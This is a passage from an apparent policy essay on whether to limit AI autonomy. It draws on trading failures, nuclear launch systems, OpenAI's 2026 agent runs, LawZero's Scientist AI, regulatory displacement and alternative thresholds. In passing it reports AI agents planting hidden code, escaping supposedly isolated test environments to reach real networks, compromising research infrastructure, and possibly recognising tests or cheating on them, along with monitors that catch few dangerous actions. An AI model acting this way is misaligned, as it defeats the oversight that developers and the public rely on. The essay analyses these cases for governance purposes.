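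The cluster of cryptocurrency trades has an average risk of 2.2. That is plausible for a single trade, but two well-known stock market failures involved enormous numbers of ordinary trades.

### Knight Capital and the flash crash

Knight Capital was a US firm that used an automated router to send its customers' orders to the stock market. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on August 1, some orders triggered an old, defective function that Knight had never removed. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly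 bankrupted it.

A simple formula helps to explain how such small actions did so much damage. Let *r* be the number of actions per second, *t* the number of seconds before someone stops the system, *d* the average damage per action, and *u* the share of the damage that people can undo. The lasting damage is roughly:

*L* = *r* × *t* × *d* × (1 − *u*)

Knight's router sent about 1,500 orders per second for 2,700 seconds. If none of the loss was recoverable, each order cost the firm an average of only about $115. At that average, stopping the router after one minute would have limited the loss to around $10 million.

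Human supervision reduces *t* only if people pay attention and know what to do. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. Even after staff knew something was wrong, the firm kept sending orders while staff looked for the cause, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and for not linking its trading account to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure. Either control would probably have greatly reduced the loss without making the router less autonomous. The EU's trading rules now require similar automatic controls.

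Damage can also spread from one system to others. On May 6, 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth more than $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor could have managed the sale manually, but chose a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That rule was dangerous in a panic, because heavier trading made the program sell faster even as prices fell.

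High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales, CNNMoney (2010) reports, but investors were already nervous about Europe's debt crisis. Other traders who exploit price differences between markets then spread the shock to other markets. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the agency that regulates futures trading, describes "widespread disruption" within minutes in *Crash Cart*. He thought there was no single culprit. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss to close down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

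The formula fits the flash crash less well than Knight's failure because much of the damage came from how other people and programs reacted. How far the selling program's effects spread depended on its connections to them. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped break the cycle by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then began to recover. Exchanges later canceled many of the most extreme stock trades.

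Neither event was a catastrophe. Both systems could do little except trade, and neither could form a plan for gaining power, but they were still dangerous because they acted quickly in a market that millions of people share. If similar software controlled electricity or water supplies, the damage could include deaths.

### Automated nuclear launch

A system that launches nuclear missiles without human approval could cause a catastrophe with a single action. In the formula, *d* is enormous. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so *u* is zero, and stopping the system after its first mistake would be too late.

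Past false alarms suggest that a human decision can matter a great deal here. Besides the American alarm in 1980, a Soviet satellite system indicated in September 1983 that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. An automatic launch system connected to the same satellites would have had no basis for rejecting the warning. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war.

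The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if a nuclear attack had cut off the country's leaders. Accounts from people involved suggest that its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to a small crew in a bunker.

A warning system that only raises an alarm is much less autonomous, but it can still contribute to a catastrophe if officials have just minutes to decide whether to believe it.

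Launching a nuclear weapon is probably the clearest case for requiring a human decision. Launch decisions are rare, so reviewers wouldn't be overwhelmed with requests, and a single mistake could kill millions of people. Requiring a human to approve a chess program's moves would do almost nothing for safety, because its mistakes are harmless.

### Whether to limit only general-purpose systems

A supporter of autonomy limits could reply that chess programs and taxis are the wrong test, because their designers have already restricted what they can do and supervision therefore adds little protection against catastrophe. Most general-purpose agents could do many things, so how closely people supervise them might be the most important remaining difference between them.

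A legislature could limit autonomy only in general-purpose systems. Such a rule would exempt chess programs and self-driving taxis, which answers much of the complaint that autonomy limits cover harmless systems. Researchers already distinguish the two properties: Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose 2025 framework Anthropic cites, describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

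It does not answer all of it, because many general-purpose agents also do harmless work. In Anthropic's data, versions of Claude both ran the routine health checks and planted the hidden code. These two clusters had the same average autonomy but very different risks. A rule that measured risk would distinguish between them, whereas a rule based on autonomy scores would treat them alike.

The supporter can reasonably answer that a general-purpose agent's harmlessness can be temporary. An agent that checks a server's health may need permission only to read a few numbers. If an administrator mistakenly gives it a password that controls the whole network, it may be able to do far more, because the model behind it also knows how to write code and break into computers. Something similar happened in the 2026 intrusions, when a misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access that their testers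 thought the models lacked. A narrow system such as a self-driving taxi does not gain the ability to hack when someone gets a setting wrong. It therefore seems reasonable to be more cautious about unsupervised general-purpose agents than about unsupervised narrow systems, even when both are doing equally harmless work.

That answer supports controlling access at least as strongly as limiting autonomy, since the agent would be much safer if it could not use the password at all. Supervision is most useful where an agent needs dangerous access to do its job, such as permission to change settings at a power company. A person who can stop such an agent or block an irreversible action might prevent an accident that access controls would allow. An agent that only reads the company's temperature sensors needs less scrutiny, even if it runs all year.

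Restricting the rule to general-purpose systems would also leave out Knight's router and any automatic missile-launch system, so a legislature would have to cover dangerous narrow systems in another way.

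## What a limit would cost, and whether work would move abroad

Making someone supervise an agent that only reads temperature sensors would waste a little of that person's time. An autonomy limit would be a much greater burden on work that takes agents thousands or millions of steps. Companies might do less of that work, do it more slowly or move it to another country.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

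In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to expect agents to outcompete such tools.

One reason is economic. As the machine's part of a job gets faster, the human part becomes the bottleneck. Let *h* be the share of the job's time that human review takes, and let *k* be how many times faster the machine's part becomes. The whole job then speeds up by:

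speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI's work and one for review. If the AI becomes twice as fast, the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast, so review reduces the speedup only slightly. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the job becomes only about nine times as fast. The same hour of review therefore limits the speedup more as AI improves.

The human reviewer may also stop improving on the AI's work. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did well by picking among moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

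The other reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a plastic starts to melt, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because each result rules out half of what is left. An agent can choose its tests like this, but a system that learns from a fixed set of data can't. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has learned when acting doesn't help.

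This second argument is about agency and has much less bearing on autonomy. A person could approve all ten temperature tests in a few minutes and keep nearly all the benefit. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a computer, such as which photos to train on or how long to work on a hard question, and no regulator has proposed that people approve those. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself, which affected nothing outside the game.

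The economic argument is a bigger problem for an autonomy limit, but it applies only where speed matters and the person contributes little. Eric Drexler disputed it in 2019, arguing that narrow tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agents. The results from 2026 give some idea of how much it is worth to let AI systems act without approval.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

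The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

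At several points, people directed this work. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used a coding agent to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

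But nobody could have approved the individual steps. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). One person reading at normal speed would need more than 3,000 working years to read all of that. Reviewing only the messages, at ten seconds each, would have taken 7,500 hours, or about 85 people working around the clock for the whole run, and few of them would have understood what they were approving.

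But the agents needed little freedom to act in the outside world. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout. A limit on only those actions that have outside effects, as Osogami suggests, would hardly have restricted the project. The project did need a great deal of computing time, and OpenAI's executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

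Even a stricter rule might have done little harm. If the law had made the agents stop every eight hours for a two-hour human review, the run would have taken about 108 hours. The problem had been open for 90 years, so another day would have made little difference to mathematics. It might have mattered more to OpenAI, which started the project after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the famous prize problems. A delay that barely affects the public can still make a company lose its lead, and companies will lobby or relocate based on their own losses.

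Mathematics is also an unusually easy case because a proof checker can establish that the final result is correct without anyone reading the steps. There is no such checker for a new drug or a company reorganization.

### Research tasks inside a company

OpenAI has also estimated how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

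These figures don't show how much of the work depended on agents not needing approval. A task counts as unaided if nobody had to step in, and an agent that can finish alone could usually finish if somebody had to approve its actions. But approving every action would take time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every human workday. If an agent takes one action every 30 seconds, that comes to almost 3,000 actions a day per researcher. At ten seconds per approval, a researcher would spend more than eight hours a day approving them.

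Human help is still valuable on the harder tasks. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Research in 2026 therefore resembles the middle period of advanced chess, when a person and a program together did better than the program alone. A rule requiring people to check the agent's work occasionally might be less burdensome than the approval arithmetic suggests, because researchers already do some of this by choice. That could change quickly if the share of tasks that agents complete unaided keeps rising.

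OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some now use up to $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, but a company that devotes this much computing power to agents would have a strong reason to resist a law that made most of it useless.

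### What needs freedom from approval

Long autonomous runs are valuable for different reasons, and a limit would affect them differently.

| Work | Could a person approve each step? | Does it need to act outside a closed environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a mathematical proof | No, there are too many steps | No |
| Monitoring a training run | Yes, if it only raises alarms | Only to read the company's systems |
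| Writing software | Yes, but slowly | Not until somebody releases the software |
| Driving a taxi | No, there isn't time | Yes |

The case for letting AI act without human approval is strongest for driverless taxis. Waymo's crash rates imply that its cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles. A law that required a person to approve each turn would give up that benefit. But a legislature could exempt narrow systems such as taxis with little risk of catastrophe, so the benefit would be lost mainly if the law were carelessly drafted.

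Much of the rest could continue in closed environments, where a limit on outside actions would not interfere with it. That strengthens the case for a limit, provided the environments really are closed. OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's agents reached real companies' networks from tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A legal exemption for closed environments would have to require testing whether they are closed, because a developer's belief that they are is weak evidence.

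No exemption would remove all the drawbacks of a limit. Agents that answer customers, repair servers or book travel are useful because they act on the outside world, and requiring approval for those actions would make the agents less convenient. No published study estimates the total cost to the economy, and estimates based on today's agents would soon be out of date.

### Whether a system without goals could do the same work

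Another way to keep the benefits is to build AI that is very knowledgeable but doesn't pursue goals. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues for developing AI as a tool, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes one attempt at something similar. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, works from the premise that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens in it.

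The design, called Scientist AI, appears in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It has four main parts:

1. Software labels the training data to separate facts from claims. If a blog says that a vaccine causes an illness, the data records that the blog made this claim. The system then has to explain why somebody wrote it, and need not believe it or imitate the writer.
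2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the data and whatever the user has specified.
3. Training rewards the predictor for explaining the data well. It never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read its answers, so it has no direct incentive to manipulate them.
4. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles any actions. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer or taking an action would cause harm.

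The guardrail compares two predictions. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer, and *p*₀ the chance if it stays silent. The system calculates:

Δ = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

The system withholds an answer if Δ reaches a threshold the designers have chosen. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 has a Δ of about 2.3. An answer that raises it from 1% to about 9% has the same Δ but adds thousands of times as much probability of harm, so designers would need to choose the threshold with the particular harm in mind.

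Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and *C* the most that training could multiply that share. Then:

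chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

In one illustration of the theorem, a mental health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail makes 100 wrong judgments about each of them. If only one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem rightly doesn't assume independence. A predictor that had failed to learn how a certain kind of flattery harms people might make all 10,000 errors for that reason alone. The proof shows what would have to be true for the design to be safe, but not whether it is true, because nobody can yet calculate *C* or *R* for a real system.

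Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the argument. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or harm from honest mistakes. The labeling step has only a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm. The guardrail could also approve many answers that are acceptable individually but harmful together, like the long sequences of harmless actions that worry Osogami.

Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero is receiving C$300 million in government support, which will pay for computing power in Canada and an office in Berlin. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* says the organization plans to show its first working products in 2027. Until it does, there is no evidence on whether such a system can keep most of the benefit of agents.

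A predictor seems able to provide some of the benefit. LawZero expects its system to suggest hypotheses in medicine and climate science, and a good predictor could help a chemist choose which of a thousand molecules to test first. It is less clear how a predictor would solve the Navier–Stokes problem. It can estimate how likely a conjecture is to be true and sketch a proof, but finding a full proof also requires searching, trying ideas and building on the ones that work. In LawZero's design, the surrounding code would do that, perhaps for days without human involvement.

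Scientist AI therefore gives little support to a limit on autonomy as such. It will first be used to monitor other companies' agents and block actions it rates as too risky. Those agents would still act without human approval. If the design works, it would make autonomous systems safer and could weaken the case for limiting them.

### Uber's move to Arizona

A limit could also fail because the work moves elsewhere. Uber's dispute with California over driverless test cars is a small example. Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck the day after California revoked their registrations in December 2016. Arizona required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Its governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting the state on social media as an alternative to California (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California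 to Arizona*). Uber said it was "excited to have the support of Governor Ducey" (CNNMoney, 2016, *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*).

California's rules may not have been the only reason Uber moved its tests to Arizona. Fortune (2016) noted that Uber already had operations in Arizona and might have been planning to test there anyway. Uber later returned to California, where it got a permit in March 2017 and resumed testing on a small scale. About 20 other companies already had California permits when Uber left, and many more got them later. They apparently thought access to the state's engineers and roads justified the paperwork.

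Uber had planned to put two people in the front of each test car in San Francisco. In Arizona, it had only one person in each car by March 2018, when a car with a distracted operator killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests after the crash, and the company closed its Arizona program two months later. The National Transportation Safety Board later listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

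The evidence doesn't establish whether moving the tests to Arizona caused Herzberg's death. California's permit also required only one safety driver, and a distracted driver could have hit someone in San Francisco. California would have had more power to demand information and to stop the tests before anyone died, but nobody knows whether it would have used that power. The case shows that a company can take its machines across a border in a day, and that a government eager for investment may help it. Arizona suspended the tests only after someone had died, which would be too late if the risk were a catastrophe.

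### What happened to polluting industry

Economists have studied displacement for decades in pollution regulation. If one place makes factories pay to clean up, the factories may move to a place that doesn't.

Michael Greenstone found that between 1972 and 1987, US counties that had to meet strict rules under the Clean Air Act lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to counties that did not. Some of those jobs probably moved to the less regulated counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer.

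The effects look smaller between countries. In 2008, Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that US industries with the largest increases in pollution control costs also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, the increase in net imports they attributed to regulation was equal to about 10% of the growth in trade. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict environmental rules reduce trade and employment in the most affected industries, at least in the short run, but that the effects are small compared with other influences on where companies produce.

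AI work may be more likely than polluting industry to move abroad, for two reasons. First, pollution control is usually a small part of a factory's costs, whereas an autonomy limit could make some products many times slower or ban them. Second, polluting factories such as steel mills are hard to move, and Levinson, Josh Ederington and Jenny Minier found larger effects in industries that can relocate easily. A software company can rent computers in another country within hours and deliver its product across borders at almost no cost. However, the largest AI data centers need a great deal of electricity and take years to build, so the biggest projects may be harder to move than smaller ones.

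Work can also become more harmful when it moves. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, exports of used car batteries to Mexico rose sharply, and Mexican recycling plants expanded. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that airborne lead fell near the affected American plants, while babies within two miles of the Mexican plants were born less healthy.

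When lead pollution moved to Mexico, Americans still breathed cleaner air. But moving an AI project abroad would not protect the country that drove it out if the project could cause a pandemic or take over computer networks around the world. That country would also have less power to inspect the project or shut it down.

### When displacement would make a limit backfire

A simple calculation helps to separate a leaky limit from one that makes things worse. Call the risk of an average AI project 1 before the law takes effect. Let *s* be the risk of a project that stays and obeys the limit, *m* the risk of one that moves abroad, and *f* the share that move. Total risk rises if:

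(1 − *f*)*s* + *fm* > 1, or *f* > (1 − *s*) / (*m* − *s*)

As an invented example, suppose each project starts with a risk of 1, and a limit cuts this to 0.4 for projects that stay. Suppose also that the risk rises to 1.5 for projects that move abroad, because nobody supervises them as closely. The limit then raises total risk only if more than about 55% of projects leave. If 30% leave, total risk still falls by more than a quarter.

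| Risk if a project stays | Risk if it leaves | Share that must leave before total risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23% |
| 0.86 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 1 | It cannot rise |

The third row shows a limit that depends on tired reviewers. If they catch only about 14% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, the limit does little good at home, so even a fairly small shift of work abroad cancels out the benefit.

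The calculation also assumes that the projects that leave are typical. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 projects have a risk of 0.5 each and the other ten have a risk of 5.5 each, for a total of 100. The limit again cuts the risk of every project that stays by 60%, and moving raises a project's risk by half. If only the ten most dangerous projects leave, their combined risk rises from 55 to 82.5, while the combined risk of the 90 that stay falls from 45 to 18. Total risk therefore rises slightly, to 100.5, even though 90% of projects obey the limit.

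It is hard to predict whether the dangerous projects would be the ones to move abroad. The most ambitious developers have the most to lose from a limit, but they also have the largest data centers and the most to gain from selling to big customers at home. Criminals would ignore the law, so the risk they pose would stay about the same.

Work can also move somewhere safer. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure environments. Over the following week, computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while computing power for other models rose by 17%. OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for about 85% of the drop. Almost as much research continued, but more of it used models that the company considered less dangerous. In the formula, *m* is below 1 in this case. A law that restricted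 only the riskiest uses of agents might have a similar effect by making closed environments or closer supervision the easiest alternative.

### What would keep work at home

Governments of large markets have some power over developers elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, and an autonomy limit could do the same. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to obey it to sell agents to French customers. Many companies would probably sell the same version of their product everywhere, as some did in response to European privacy rules, if a separate version cost too much to maintain.

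But this power covers only products that cross the border. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model it had not released. A company could run such a model without supervision in a country with lax rules and sell only the results, such as a drug design or a better chip. Customs officers can't tell how often humans approved the work behind a drug design. Restricting market access therefore offers the least protection against unsupervised work inside AI companies, where the most capable models are.

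Restricting the supply of chips is a more promising way to control the largest projects. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run leading models, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print their finest features. The countries where these companies are based could block chip shipments to data centers in places without acceptable rules. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the terms several times and some chips have reached China illegally.

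Chip controls would be less useful for enforcing a limit on autonomy than for enforcing a limit on the size of training runs. A chip works the same way whether or not a person approves an agent's steps, so the supplier would have to rely on inspections or on reports from the data center. Small operations would escape the controls altogether. If the Navier–Stokes run cost $5 million, its 10,000 agents cost about $500 each for 88 hours of work. Ten agents would cost $5,000, and export controls can't reliably stop someone from renting that much computing power.

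Agreement between the United States and China would help most, because they have the leading developers and a company leaving one country could hardly avoid operating in the other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

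None of this amounts to a limit on autonomy. "Human control" could mean that a person approves every important step, or only that somebody has the authority to switch the system off. The most specific precedent covers a single decision. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments can agree more easily to reserve one action for people than to cap the number of steps an agent takes, and both sides have an interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war. Each would also find it hard to verify the other's compliance with a general cap, since either could quickly remove the approval steps from its own software.

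Each side would worry that the other was cheating, but how tempted each is to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks the agents are. If both governments think that unsupervised agents would give them an economic or military lead at little risk, neither will want to limit them. If they think that losing control of the agents would be as disastrous for the country responsible as for everyone else, each has a reason to limit its own even without a treaty. Smaller countries pose a different problem, because one with few AI companies could attract investment with lax rules while the rest of the world bore most of the risk.

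Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest part of the problem. A user can run one on rented or private computers with no approval steps, and neither the user nor the developer has to move abroad. Law-abiding companies would mostly still obey a limit, because they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them. People who intend harm, and hobbyists who don't think the rule should apply to them, could ignore it with little chance of being caught.

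The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a limit enforced only by the providers of closed models would mostly provide a delay. If the gap were six months, people would have about that long to fix software flaws or tighten DNA screening before anyone could run an equally capable agent without supervision. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so a lasting limit would need China's cooperation even if no American or European company moved abroad.

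## Other variables and combinations of variables

Instead of autonomy, a regulator could base rules on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, the field it is used in, what it can access, or the size of the company behind it. Training compute has the advantage that users can't change it after release, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its approval steps in minutes. Each of these variables misses some risks, so most laws and proposals use more than one.

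### Training compute

Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* gives a common rule of thumb for language models. If *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ training operations, more than three times the EU's threshold. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the chips the developer used.

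In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes prohibiting models that use more than 10²⁷ operations in training or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap on running speed addresses one danger of autonomy, since slower systems give people more time to react, but a cluster that size could probably still run thousands of agents at once. Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips, which could report their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing a license for a set amount of computation.

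Developers can partly escape a limit on training computation by using a large model to teach a small one. Aguirre would close this gap by counting the large model's training too. More efficient training methods are harder to address. He cites research that found the computation needed to reach a given performance at recognizing images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model with about 10²⁵ operations five years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would cover more ordinary computing each time.

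Training compute is also a poor predictor of some harms. It leaves out the ability an agent gains from computation while running, which is Osogami's main complaint, and it misses small specialized models. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one 100,000th of GPT-4's training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, tried to address this with a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, exceeded it, but AlphaFold would have fallen hundreds of times below it, based on outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

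### Tested dangerous capabilities

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Testing measures capability directly. An evaluator gives the model problems in virology or asks it to break into a practice network, and the law applies if the model does well enough. This covers a chatbot that can help a poisoner, even if it never takes an action.

A developer can run these tests only once the model exists, and by then thieves could steal it and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Breaking into the practice network proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have needed better software around it or recognized that it was being tested. METR's trouble with cheating and with tasks that had become too easy shows that even careful tests can give uncertain results.

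Whether a model counts as dangerous could also depend on which kind of test the law requires. In the biology trials, AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer problems but gave them no clear advantage at completing the core laboratory tasks. Developers would have a reason to prefer tests that make their models look safer, and outsiders can't check the results without access to the models.

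A capability threshold exempts weak systems, so it should sacrifice fewer benefits than a general limit on autonomy. But many dangerous skills are also useful. The ability to find flaws in software helps both those who repair it and those who attack it, so a ban above the threshold would sacrifice many more benefits than a requirement to check who is using the model.

### Field of use

Regulators already control dangerous activities in many industries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the examples of cars, which need road safety rules, and classroom assistants, which need rules that protect children. The EU's AI Act lists hiring, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure among its high-risk uses. Companies that sell software for these uses must meet extra requirements.

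A rule that limits what AI may be used for is cheap, and it is fairly easy to verify at sites that inspectors already visit. It can also be very precise, as in the proposal to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. It works best for narrow systems, such as driverless taxis, because they have only one job.

General-purpose systems have no single field, and a developer may never learn that a customer has moved an agent from office work to a power station. Companies can also understate what a product does, for example by calling a medical app a wellness app. People who intend a massacre will not declare their field, so the rule can reach them only through a supplier, such as a company that sells DNA.

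### Access and permissions

A law could instead restrict what a system can reach. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a framework for banks, show how a regulator might put a number on this. They give each of an agent's software tools a weight for the harm it could do:

| What the tool can do | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read internal data | 0.5 | Searching the bank's records |
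| Read outside data | 1 | Following market prices |
| Make changes that people can undo | 2.5 | Writing a draft |
| Make changes that people can't undo | 5 | Sending a wire transfer |

The other agents a system can interact with matter too. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the interacting agents. One organization may govern them all, several organizations may share an agreed set of rules, or the agents may interact on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. An organization has less power to prevent failures in each successive setting, even if its own agent stays the same.

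An administrator sets permissions before the agent starts, and an auditor can test them by trying to reach the internet from inside the agent's environment. This test is much easier than finding out whether a reviewer is paying attention. It is also necessary, since Anthropic's testers mistakenly believed that their models had no internet access. A skilled agent may still find a password that gives it more access than intended, so the written permissions may not cover everything it can reach.

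Restricting what an agent can access does little to reduce its usefulness when its job is small, but an agent that repairs servers needs the power to change them. Such restrictions also do nothing about a chatbot that only tells someone how to make a weapon. The law could address that problem by limiting who can use the system, for instance by requiring a virology model's provider to check that its customers work at real laboratories.

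### The size of the developer

Some laws set duties based on the company developing the AI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A US discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also defines "large frontier developer" as a separate category, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

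Accountants already audit revenue, so regulators can measure a company's size early and cheaply. Splitting in two does little to help a company avoid a revenue threshold if the law counts its affiliates' revenue, as California's does. A threshold also spares startups the cost of compliance.

A developer's size is a poor guide to whether its system could cause a catastrophe, though. Safe Superintelligence, whose stated goal is to build safe superintelligent AI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, so a revenue threshold would not have covered it. Such a threshold would also exempt a university laboratory with a powerful virology model, yet might cover a huge company's harmless software. Size seems more useful for deciding how much paperwork a developer can handle.

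### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. In his scheme, a system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. It is strong in generality if it can do many kinds of task, including ones its developers did not train it for. The scheme has tiers of regulation, which get stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties. Some tiers require a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low.

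| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus safeguards such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
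| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in RT-4 would last until an international agreement lifted the cap. Aguirre would also impose strict liability on developers of systems that are strong in all three properties, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small or safe. This rule would reward companies for leaving out at least one of the three properties, and courts could apply it while a new agency was still writing detailed standards.

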